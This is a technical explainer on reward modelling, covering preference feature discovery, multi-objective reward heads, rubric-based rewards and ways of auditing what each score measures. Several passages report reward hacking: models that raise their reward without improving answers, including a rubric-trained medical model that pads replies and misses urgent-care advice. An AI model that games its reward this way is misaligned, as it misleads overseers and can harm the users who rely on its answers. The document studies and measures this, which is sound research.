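Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices, and the method never saw these explanations. An AI judge matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features, so many matches would have occurred anyway. The difference shows that the features capture things people mention when they compare two responses. Those things may not have decided the choice, because people may explain a choice with whatever difference is easiest to see.

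Refusing the user's request had the largest effect in Arena. At equal length, a response that refused won about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%, a gap of 31 points. In many of these pairs, one response had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had complied. Annotators for HH-RLHF showed the opposite preference, and a response that engaged with a violent or illegal request lost 14 points. A developer who pooled the two datasets would be training on contradictory labels.

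The researchers then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the highest values of this feature, so that the refusal became the chosen response, and trained a small reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on the other questions didn't change measurably. This experiment is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect. It shows that training on the original labels for those pairs had made the reward model prefer unsafe answers, although it can't show why voters had chosen those answers.

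The method is least useful for studying accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, before the analysis. The features they found mostly concern tone, format, content and willingness to answer. Because they had removed those questions, the lack of an accuracy feature is weak evidence about how much people value accuracy.

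### Split the representation into principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, take the dimensions from inside a reward model. A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, φ, and its final layer, the head, multiplies them by weights w and adds the results to get the score, w′φ. Each set of weights defines a different head, and Luo and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to get the thousands of heads in their Decomposed Reward Models.

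For every pair in the dataset, they calculate

z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. With Gemma 2B, a small language model, this gives 2,048 directions, and each can serve as a head.

The choices have little influence on the directions PCA finds. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which doesn't change the variation along any line through zero. The choices matter only through the average of z, which PCA usually subtracts. The directions therefore describe how responses differ, but which differences people like, and which end of each direction is better, still have to be found out separately.

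Luo and colleagues use a few examples from a user for this. If L_i is the average Bradley-Terry loss of head i on those examples, its weight is

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ exp(−L_j)

Three heads with losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2 would get weights of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the heads, and no further training is needed.

They tested this with 100 heads and five examples on a benchmark with separate comparisons for five attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour. The table shows how often each method picked the right response. For the random heads, it shows the result from the better of two ways of generating them.

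| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, weighted with five examples | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, weighted with five examples | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The principal components did best, but random directions gave most of the improvement with Gemma and about a third of it with Llama. Much of the benefit evidently comes from having many heads and adjusting them to the user. The "users" were also artificial, since all five examples came from a single attribute. A real patient cares about several qualities at once, and five choices would provide much less information about how to combine them.

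### Orthogonal directions need not be human dimensions

PCA's directions are always *orthogonal* (at right angles to one another), but human qualities needn't be. Suppose the differences in empathy and accuracy each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6. PCA returns (Δe + Δa)/√2, with a variance of 1.6, and (Δe − Δa)/√2, with a variance of 0.4. These are "general quality" and "warmth over accuracy", the same artificial dimensions that fitted a single label as well as the real ones did. Any positive correlation would give the same two directions.

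PCA also ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, not by how much they matter. Responses may vary widely in topic or length without anyone caring, while a change of three words may introduce a dangerous medical error.

The heads in Luo and colleagues' experiment don't correspond neatly to attributes either. One Gemma head was the best of 100 at both humour (96.4%) and user-friendliness (79.8%, tied with another head), and another was the best at both storytelling and creative language. Choosing the best of 100 heads after seeing the results also inflates their scores. With about 80 test pairs per attribute, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score about 64%. The published scores are well above that, so the heads contain information about the attributes, but Luo and colleagues didn't examine what each head represents.

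Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) compared PCA with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They extracted 32 features with each method from 27,734 pairs and used them to predict the choices of three AI judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash). A feature counted as interpretable if its description passed a test much like Movva and colleagues'.

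| Source of the 32 features | Interpretable features | AUC, by judge |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| PCA on a network trained to predict the choices | 0 to 4 | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the same network | 4 to 6 | 0.81 to 0.84 |

The autoencoder produced more than four times as many interpretable features as PCA and predicted almost as well. It can use only a few features at a time, which suits this task because a pair of responses usually differs in only a few noticeable ways. Training a network on the choices beforehand made the predictions much better but the features much harder to describe. That network also received the prompt, so it could learn that a quality matters for some questions and not for others, which a single weight per feature can't express.

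### Start from reasons in words

An analyst can avoid having to interpret a direction by starting with a description and finding the direction that fits it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, do this with a method that runs almost entirely on language models:

1. Select pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
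3. Have it condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends.
4. Have it compare options on one dimension at a time, and turn the comparisons into scores with a Bradley-Terry model.
5. Find the direction in the embeddings that best predicts each dimension's scores.

Feedback Forensics also uses named traits, but it compares each one separately with the choices of a whole group. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate all the weights of one person together, and they let that person correct them. After each choice, the program shows three inferences in plain words, for example that the person likes emotional depth in films, and the person confirms or changes them. The final weights θ minimise

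−log P(the person's choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ holds the weights that the person's corrections imply. The constant λ keeps the weights small, and μ determines how much the corrections count against the choices.

To test the method, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. The named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. They also did at least as well as PCA, so using named dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

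Corrections helped less consistently. Letting people confirm or remove inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no measurable effect for films (−0.7). Letting them choose among five levels, from "skip" to "love", raised it by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. In every case, people preferred the summaries based on their corrections, even when accuracy didn't improve. A user's approval of a preference profile therefore doesn't prove that the profile predicts what the user will choose.

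The method works less well on AI responses. Its 15 dimensions, which included conciseness, clarity, emotional resonance and depth, covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. The dimensions also overlapped more, with the other 14 predicting an average of 46% of the variation in each. Low coverage may not matter much, because people may not care about most of the variation. But Wojtowicz and colleagues ran no experiment with people on AI responses, so the gains for dilemmas and films may not carry over to chat assistants.

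### Wrong causes and missing differences

In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, because when the researchers read the pairs, they saw that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability when a user does ask about it, because a model can learn a feature that correlates with the choices without causing them.

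All of these methods can attribute votes to a feature that is only correlated with the real cause. Adding more features to the regression helps only if someone has measured that cause. Finding out whether sympathy itself wins votes would require new comparisons of replies that differ only in sympathy.

Old data also can't show the weight of a quality that never varied. If both replies in every pair describe the stool test correctly, Δa is always zero, and accuracy drops out of the weighted sum however much the judges care about it. Which qualities vary depends largely on how developers generate the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values,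 which differ more in what they recommend.

Movva and colleagues' first two steps don't use the choices, so a developer can run them before paying for labels. If none of the 32 features concerns medical errors, the developer can add pairs in which only one reply contains an error. An AI judge or a doctor should also check a sample of the original pairs, since embeddings may miss errors in them.

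## Train a reward model with separate scores and combine them

A developer with ratings of empathy, accuracy and completeness can train a reward model to predict each one. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number per reply, so the developer also has to choose a rule for combining the three scores, and that choice can change which reply ranks highest.

### One head for each dimension

The usual method is multi-objective regression. A multi-objective reward model has one head per dimension instead of a single head for the overall score, and training minimises the squared gaps between the predicted scores s and the ratings r:

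loss = (s_e − r_e)² + (s_a − r_a)² + (s_c − r_c)²

Suppose doctors rate reply A at 0.9 for empathy, 0.4 for accuracy and 0.8 for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model predicts 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The squared-error loss is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08, and the next update raises the empathy score and lowers the accuracy score. Bradley-Terry training on the overall choice can't adjust the two separately, because it gives A only one score.

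Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, regression scores also keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a developer can compare them across prompts and discard any reply with a predicted accuracy below 0.5. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, while its regression models' scores typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of the ratings.

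### The combining rule decides which reply wins

Suppose the model gives reply A exactly the doctors' ratings, and gives reply B 0.2 for empathy, 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for completeness.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.50 | A |
| Weights for a medical question (empathy 0.1, accuracy 0.7, completeness 0.2) | 0.53 | 0.73 | B |
| Accuracy of at least 0.5, then equal weights | 0 | 0.50 | B |
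| Accuracy and completeness of at least 0.5, then equal weights | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Fixed weights are the simplest choice, but they apply the same trade-off to a medical question and a request for a poem. If the remaining weight is split equally between empathy and completeness, B wins once accuracy has more than 52% of the total. A developer may want that much weight on accuracy for medical questions but not for a message about a bereavement. Weights that depend on the prompt solve this problem, but something has to set them for each prompt.

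With any weighted sum, a strength in one dimension can make up for a fault in another. Under equal weights, A's lead of 0.7 in empathy more than offsets its deficit of 0.5 in accuracy. A minimum threshold prevents this, so it suits a doctor who would reject any reply with a dangerous error. The threshold usefully shows that neither reply in the last row of the table is good enough to send, but its drawback is that a language model learns nothing from a batch of replies that all score zero.

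*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of all the criterion scores. This rule is strict enough that if accuracy and completeness were both essential, a reply scoring 0.9 on each would receive zero reward.

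### ArmoRM: nineteen heads and a gate

ArmoRM is a reward model that scores a reply on several objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They built it in two stages on top of an existing reward model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on overall preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze this backbone, so later training did not change how it represents a reply.

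In the first stage, the researchers fitted 19 heads to ratings from eight datasets. The heads cover qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and the readability of code, but not empathy. The datasets used different scales, so the researchers converted every rating to a 0 to 1 scale. Most responses had ratings for only a few of the 19 qualities, and the loss ignored the missing ones. The researchers gave similar qualities separate heads if different judges had rated them, such as "correctness", rated by human annotators, and "truthfulness", rated by GPT-4.

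With a frozen backbone, fitting the heads is ordinary linear regression, which the researchers ran on a CPU. But the heads can use only the distinctions that the backbone retains after training on overall preferences. If the backbone represents a missing fact and a wrong fact in the same way, no linear head can score them differently.

In the second stage, the researchers trained a gating network, a small neural network that takes the backbone's representation of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. They trained the gating network with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets, about a million pairs in all.

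The gate therefore learns whichever weights best predict the judges' choices. If the judges of medical replies tended to miss errors, it would learn to give accuracy little weight on medical questions. A developer who disagrees can see and replace those weights, which a single score doesn't allow. The gate also takes only the prompt as input, so it can't give accuracy more weight when a reply contains a dangerous error.

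### The correction for length

Most of ArmoRM's scores correlated strongly with its score for verbosity. Since the gate's weights can't be negative, the final reward would have favoured long replies. The researchers therefore adjusted each score before combining them:

r'_i = r_i − λ_i r_verbose

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. If they had used ordinary correlation instead, λ_i would be the slope of a regression line, and a value of 0.6 would mean that responses one point higher on verbosity score 0.6 points higher on that quality, on average.

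Take a λ of 0.6 for completeness and two replies to the patient. The longer one has a completeness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.9, and the shorter one has 0.5 and 0.2:

- Longer reply: 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.26
- Shorter reply: 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.38

The shorter reply now counts as more complete. For these two replies, the order flips at any λ above 0.43. This is the right result if padding inflated the longer reply's completeness score. But if the extra length comes from useful advice, the correction removes credit for real completeness, just as Arena's style control can. Zero correlation across all of UltraFeedback also doesn't guarantee zero correlation on medical questions.

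### Why ArmoRM's score doesn't isolate the benefit of separate scores

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while a Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM did much better on difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1) and on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4).

Wang, Xiong and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, but ArmoRM was also trained on more data than the Bradley-Terry model it was compared with. It took its backbone from that model, then was trained on hundreds of thousands of ratings and the gate's preference pairs. The extra data included ratings of code and judgments of steps in mathematical solutions, which could have improved the reasoning score without any separate heads. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would have trained a single overall head on the same extra data.

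Part of ArmoRM's gain in RewardBench's difficult chat category may also come from learning GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback ratings that ArmoRM trained on, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues point out that some of the category's correct answers come from GPT-4 too.

### A comparison with matched data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is a better test because its models learned from judgments of the same responses. The responses come from an NVIDIA dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2*. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Annotators also chose the better response in each pair and said how much better it was.

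Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these judgments in several ways:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on the choices | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with the loss multiplied by the strength of the preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then strength-weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

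These scores leave out a group of older test sets that ArmoRM's 89.0 includes at half weight. Without them, ArmoRM scores 90.8.

Adding four attributes to helpfulness didn't raise the score, even though the researchers chose the five weights by searching for the ones that scored best on RewardBench itself. The 0.6-point gap is small enough to be chance, and the five-attribute model did better on difficult chat (85.5 against 84.2). Still, a large advantage for separate scores should have been visible here.

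The correlations between the ratings explain most of this result. Wang, Dong and colleagues report how closely each attribute followed helpfulness:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 |

The guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", and correctness includes completeness. The two ratings have a correlation of 0.943, which means they share 89% of their variance, so a separate correctness head adds little. Most responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and the researchers think this is why coherence predicts helpfulness only moderately. Complexity and verbosity had little relation to helpfulness.

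The correlation of 0.943 is also too high for the errors in the two ratings to be independent. Annotators agreed at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness. If we treat that as the reliability of one person's ratings, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.92, and two such averages with independent errors could correlate at no more than 0.92. The same people gave both ratings, so some of their errors must have affected both, as happens with a halo effect.

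Helpfulness scores also nearly matched annotators' preferences. The difference in helpfulness between two responses correlated at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. But annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness, so the preferences contained some additional information. That may be why training on both kinds of judgment worked best.

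The experiment shows that near-duplicate ratings don't help predict an overall choice. It can't show what happens when dimensions conflict, as they do in the patient's case, because HelpSteer2 has no empathy rating and combines accuracy and completeness in one rating. RewardBench tests overall choices, which a rating of overall quality should predict well. A developer might accept a slightly lower score to be able to see and change the weight on accuracy.

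The weights give little control if the scores overlap. For reinforcement learning, Wang, Dong and colleagues combined their scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Correctness had the largest weight, yet training with one common algorithm lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. But helpfulness and correctness were correlated at 0.94, so the formula mostly rewarded overall quality despite the different weights.

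### Train the overall and separate scores together

Overall choices are plentiful and good ratings are scarce, so it makes sense to train one model on both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give a shared backbone one head for the overall preference and several for the separate ratings. They add the two losses together:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss on the choices + squared error on the ratings

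Unlike in ArmoRM, the backbone is trained too, so the ratings can change how the backbone represents a response. The choices and ratings can come from different prompts and responses.

The researchers prove two theorems about this method. One states that, once training has converged and under certain conditions, every reply satisfies

average of the separate scores ≥ c × overall score − ε

where c and ε are constants that aren't negative. The main condition is that replies with higher overall scores tend to have higher separate ratings. The researchers conclude that a high overall score guarantees a respectable level of quality on the separate attributes.

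The guarantee is weaker than that. If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, a reply with an overall score of 1 must average at least 0.3 across the separate scores. A reply with 0.9 for empathy, 0.8 for completeness and 0 for accuracy averages 0.57, so it passes easily. The theorem also assumes that the numbers in the model's representation are bounded, which means all the scores are bounded too. The inequality therefore always holds for some large enough ε, and it is informative only if ε is small.

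The other theorem is that, given enough data, training both kinds of head jointly gives each a lower expected error than training it alone. Intuitively, this is because both datasets help to estimate the same backbone. The proof assumes that the same backbone parameters are right for both tasks, so it doesn't cover cases where predicting choices and predicting ratings require different representations.

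The experiments are more persuasive. The team tested for *reward hacking*, in which a language model raises its reward without giving better answers. They used each reward model to train a small language model, Gemma 2B, with reinforcement learning. They also used it for best-of-n sampling, in which Gemma generated up to 405 responses to a prompt and the reward model picked one. A larger reward model, which the team called the gold model, then scored the results. If the reward model's score rises while the gold score falls, the language model or the sampling has exploited a weakness in the reward model.

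The harder version of the test used prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. Gold scores fell during reinforcement learning for a rival method with separate heads for quality and length, and in best-of-n sampling for another that adds a text-generation task to reward model training. The jointly trained model beat every rival in both tests. It did about as well with only its overall head as with all its heads, so the ratings seem to have improved the backbone itself.

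For this test the team used ratings only of responses already in the preference data, so the joint model had extra labels but no extra text. This makes the comparison much better controlled than ArmoRM's. The test's weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model trained on overall preferences. If it had learned not to penalize confident errors, the test would not detect them either. With a larger backbone, Mistral 7B, the ordinary reward model showed no clear hacking on the new prompts, though the joint model still did better.

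Joint training also helped the separate heads. In one setting with Mistral 7B, their average score on RewardBench rose from 66.0 with ratings alone to 79.9 with ratings and choices. The joint model had more data here, though, because the comparison model never saw the 40,000 preference pairs. Averaging the outputs of separately trained overall and multi-objective models did worse in best-of-n sampling than using the overall model alone, because the multi-objective model was too weak.

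### Three scores for empathy

None of these models has a head for empathy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, divide empathy into three parts, following a psychological theory in which empathy passes back and forth between the person seeking support and the person giving it. An AI judge scores each part:

- *Resonation* is how well the model understands the user's feelings and needs. The model writes a short analysis before it replies, and the judge scores that analysis.
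- *Expression* is how well the reply conveys this understanding.
- *Reception* is how supported the user would probably feel.

PERM combines these scores with a harmonic mean:

empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ordinary mean is 0.70 but the harmonic mean is 0.54. The harmonic mean therefore penalizes one low score more than a weighted sum does, without the sudden drop to zero that a threshold causes.

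A fourth score covers the general quality of the reply, including whether it is clear, accurate and free of flattery. It can only lower the reward, by half the amount the score falls short of 1. Suppose reply A gets 0.9 on all three parts of empathy and 0.6 for general quality because of its error about cancer cells. Its reward is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If reply B gets 0.2 on each part of empathy and 1 for general quality, its reward is 0.20. PERM would strongly favour the warm reply despite its error. That may be fine for everyday emotional support, but a medical assistant would need a separate accuracy score and probably a threshold.

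Wang, Zheng and colleagues used PERM to train Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model, on 3,000 examples. On EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, the model's score rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. Training the same model with Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong general reward model with a single score, raised it only to 62.3. An AI judge also scores EQ-Bench3, so the PERM-trained model may partly have learned to write what AI judges score highly. But more than 70% of the participants in a blinded user study preferred its replies too.

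The comparison doesn't show that dividing empathy into three parts caused the gain, because PERM's judge also had detailed instructions about empathy, while the general reward model had learned from preferences about all kinds of tasks.

### Rubrics that score each criterion

PERM is similar to a rubric-based reward, in which an AI judge receives a checklist, often written for a single prompt, and marks each criterion as met or not. A formula then combines the marks. In the patient example, the criteria might be that the reply acknowledges the patient's fear, says that the test detects traces of blood, and advises a colonoscopy.

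*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that an overall verdict dilutes differences on individual criteria, which is one reason to judge each criterion separately. Suppose two replies differ by one point on a single criterion. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge who compares them on that criterion alone picks the better one 73% of the time. If the judge weighs ten criteria equally, the difference shrinks to 0.1 and the figure falls to 52.5%. Detecting this smaller effect would take nearly a hundred times as many comparisons.

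Combining separate scores can also reduce error. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that if a judge makes independent errors on different criteria, adding up the marks averages them out. With ten equal criteria, the typical error falls to about a third. Errors that the criteria share, such as a preference for long replies, don't average out.

Judges can also mark a criterion as met when it isn't. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" and tests for it by removing the required evidence from a response and checking whether the judge still marks the criterion as met.

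A combined reward can be bad even when each criterion is scored correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, another small language model, on medical questions, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. It then used HealthBench questions to measure *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

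| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Each criterion marked, then added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups that also fail if the reply does something harmful | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

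Training on a weighted sum of the scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A weighted sum gives the same reward for a reminder to drink water as for an equally weighted decision about urgent care, and the reminder is much easier to learn.

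The researchers could see this incentive before training. Adding an unexplained item to the original model's answers raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Neither shorter answers nor different weights solved the problem. A version with answers 42% shorter scored 27.1 for appropriateness, and one with different weights scored 25.3.

Grouping works like a threshold. If a group contains "advises a colonoscopy" and "explains why it matters", a reply that omits the colonoscopy earns nothing from that group, however many other facts it includes. But one overall score for the same checklist did as well as the rewritten groups, so marking each criterion separately had no advantage here, and adding up the separate marks did harm. All the trained versions in the table remained far below the original model's 54.1, because a reply could still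 earn more by adding material for other groups.

An AI judge produced both measures, so doctors might disagree with some of its verdicts. But two AI judges that saw no checklist also preferred the original model to the one trained on the weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of pairs. The effect varied by task. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by smaller amounts in science and general dialogue, and raised it by 16 points in creative and other writing.

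### Reward models in 2026

A single overall score is still competitive for general use. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose the single-score model Skywork-Reward-V2 for their comparison because it ranked first on RewardBench 2, the newer version of RewardBench. The original RewardBench has little room left to separate good models, since Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had already scored 94.1 on it in October 2024 by extending the best model in their comparison.

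Developers increasingly use rubrics where no program can check an answer. Most research on rubrics has tried to write better criteria, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and the scores usually still go into a weighted sum. Rubrics are easier to change than trained heads, because a developer can add a criterion by writing a sentence instead of collecting thousands of ratings. But each added criterion gives the judge more to check for every reply in training.

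Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, reduce that cost with a model from educational testing. It treats each criterion like an exam question:

P(criterion met) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the quality of the reply, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is how sharply the criterion separates good replies from bad ones. A criterion that almost every reply meets gives little information about which reply is better, so the judge can skip it. With this model in place of fixed points, the average score over four datasets was 1.7 points higher than with a standard training method. With half the criteria, the average was within 0.1 points of the standard method's average with all the criteria.

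The model has only one θ, so it treats every criterion as a measure of the same underlying quality. That is reasonable for a checklist of medical facts. It would fail for the two replies to the patient, because one does better on the empathy criteria and the other on the accuracy criteria. A developer would need a separate θ for each dimension and a rule for combining them.

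## Check that each score measures what its name says

A developer who has trained heads for empathy, accuracy and completeness still has to check whether the three scores differ. The usual benchmark, which measures how often the model predicts overall preferences correctly, can't show this. If all three heads learned the same overall score u, the combined reward under the earlier weights for medical questions would be 0.1u + 0.7u + 0.2u = u, and the model would predict every choice exactly as well as a single-score model.

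Comparing each head with its own ratings can also mislead. In the factor analysis of the doctors' ratings, accuracy loaded at 0.88 on the shared factor, so a head that had learned only that factor would correlate at 0.88 with the doctors' accuracy ratings without detecting anything specific to accuracy.

Training can improve overall predictions by making the heads more alike. Zhang, Liu and colleagues train an overall head alongside the separate ones. They explain that when the overall head scores one response above another, training gradually adjusts the separate heads to do the same.

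Using surface form also raises models' benchmark scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues matched 55 to 67% of the labels in public sets of response pairs from surface form alone, where guessing would match 50%. The designers of RewardBench tried to keep models from scoring well by favouring long responses, but always picking the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of its pairs. A reward model that scores 90% must use more than surface form, but the score doesn't show what else it uses.

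An auditor therefore needs other evidence. Probing the model's internal representation gives the weakest evidence, and training a language model against one head is the most demanding test.

### Probe the representation

A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a label from the numbers inside a frozen model. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They ran each prompt and response through a reward model and took the list of numbers that the model's head would normally turn into a score. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on these numbers for roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, then tested it on about 1,000 others.

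The easy version has two classes per dimension, such as "correct" and "incorrect". The hard version adds a middle class, such as "partially correct". The table gives the probes' accuracy for GPM, the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the best average on both versions.

| Dimension | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Correctness | 72.6% | 51.5% |
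| Coherence | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Complexity | 91.1% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 63.0% |

No model ranked near the top on all six dimensions. The highest correctness score in the main results was 51.5%, so even with the best representation, a linear probe had difficulty distinguishing partly correct responses from correct or incorrect ones. This is a problem for building an accuracy head for medical replies, where one wrong sentence may appear among several true ones.

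Some of the high scores may mean very little. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity task, which is what we would see if all five probes had given the most common label every time. A report of a probe's accuracy needs to include the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

Wang, Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. For every dimension, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the language model's win rate on the same dimension. But the ten reward models differed in size and amount of training data, so the better ones may have been better at everything. Campbell and Fiske would have wanted the test to also compare probe accuracy on one dimension with win rates on the others, which it didn't do.

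A successful probe shows that the model represents some information, but the head may not use it. Suppose the model represents each reply by two numbers, its kindness and its count of errors, and the head labelled "accuracy" multiplies kindness by 1 and errors by 0. A probe could recover the error count perfectly, although errors never affect the accuracy score. A probe can also succeed by detecting general quality, if correct replies in its data tend to be good in other ways.

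A probe's failure is more informative than its success, because if a linear probe trained on plenty of data can't detect errors from the representation, a linear head on the same representation is unlikely to detect them either.

Wang, Huo and colleagues try to identify which dimensions a particular reward depends on. They group labelled responses into clusters and measure how far a new response's representation lies from each cluster's centre. They treat a short distance to the harmlessness clusters as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. This calculation doesn't use the head's weights, so it can't show what the head relies on. The distance does seem useful for flagging unfamiliar responses. When they skipped training examples far from every centre, the trained model's win rate was 62.5%, compared with about 57% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number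 at random.

### Edit one dimension and record every head

An auditor can test the scores by changing one quality of a reply, leaving the rest alone, and recording how each head's score changes. For example, the auditor might take a corrected version of reply A and insert the false claim that the stool test detects cancer cells. If the accuracy score falls by 0.50 and the empathy score by 0.35, the empathy score has moved 70% as much as the accuracy score (0.35 / 0.50), even though the reply is as kind as it was before.

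Two more edits complete the picture. The figures are invented.

| Edit | Change in empathy score | Change in accuracy score | Change in completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one factual error | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Remove the sympathetic opening | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Remove the advice about a colonoscopy | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

An error lowers the empathy score a lot, but removing the sympathy hardly affects the accuracy score. A correlation between the two heads wouldn't show that the leakage is mostly one-way, because correlation is symmetric.

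Leakage also weakens the developer's control over the reward. With equal weights, the error lowers the reward by (0.35 + 0.50 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.38. If the developer sets the accuracy weight to zero and splits the rest equally, the error still lowers the reward by (0.35 + 0.30) / 2, or about 0.33, so the accuracy weight has little effect on the penalty for errors.

The 70% figure depends on the scale of each score. If the standard deviation across ordinary replies is 0.25 for empathy scores and 0.20 for accuracy scores, the error moves empathy by 1.4 standard deviations and accuracy by 2.5, and the ratio falls to 56%. The auditor should report both ratios. The auditor also needs a control edit, such as replacing a true sentence with another true sentence of the same length, because any rewriting may shift the scores a little.

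People should rate the same edited replies. If their empathy ratings also fall when only a fact changes, the head has learned a halo effect from its labels, and the developer needs better ratings rather than a better model. If their ratings stay the same, the problem is in the model or its training.

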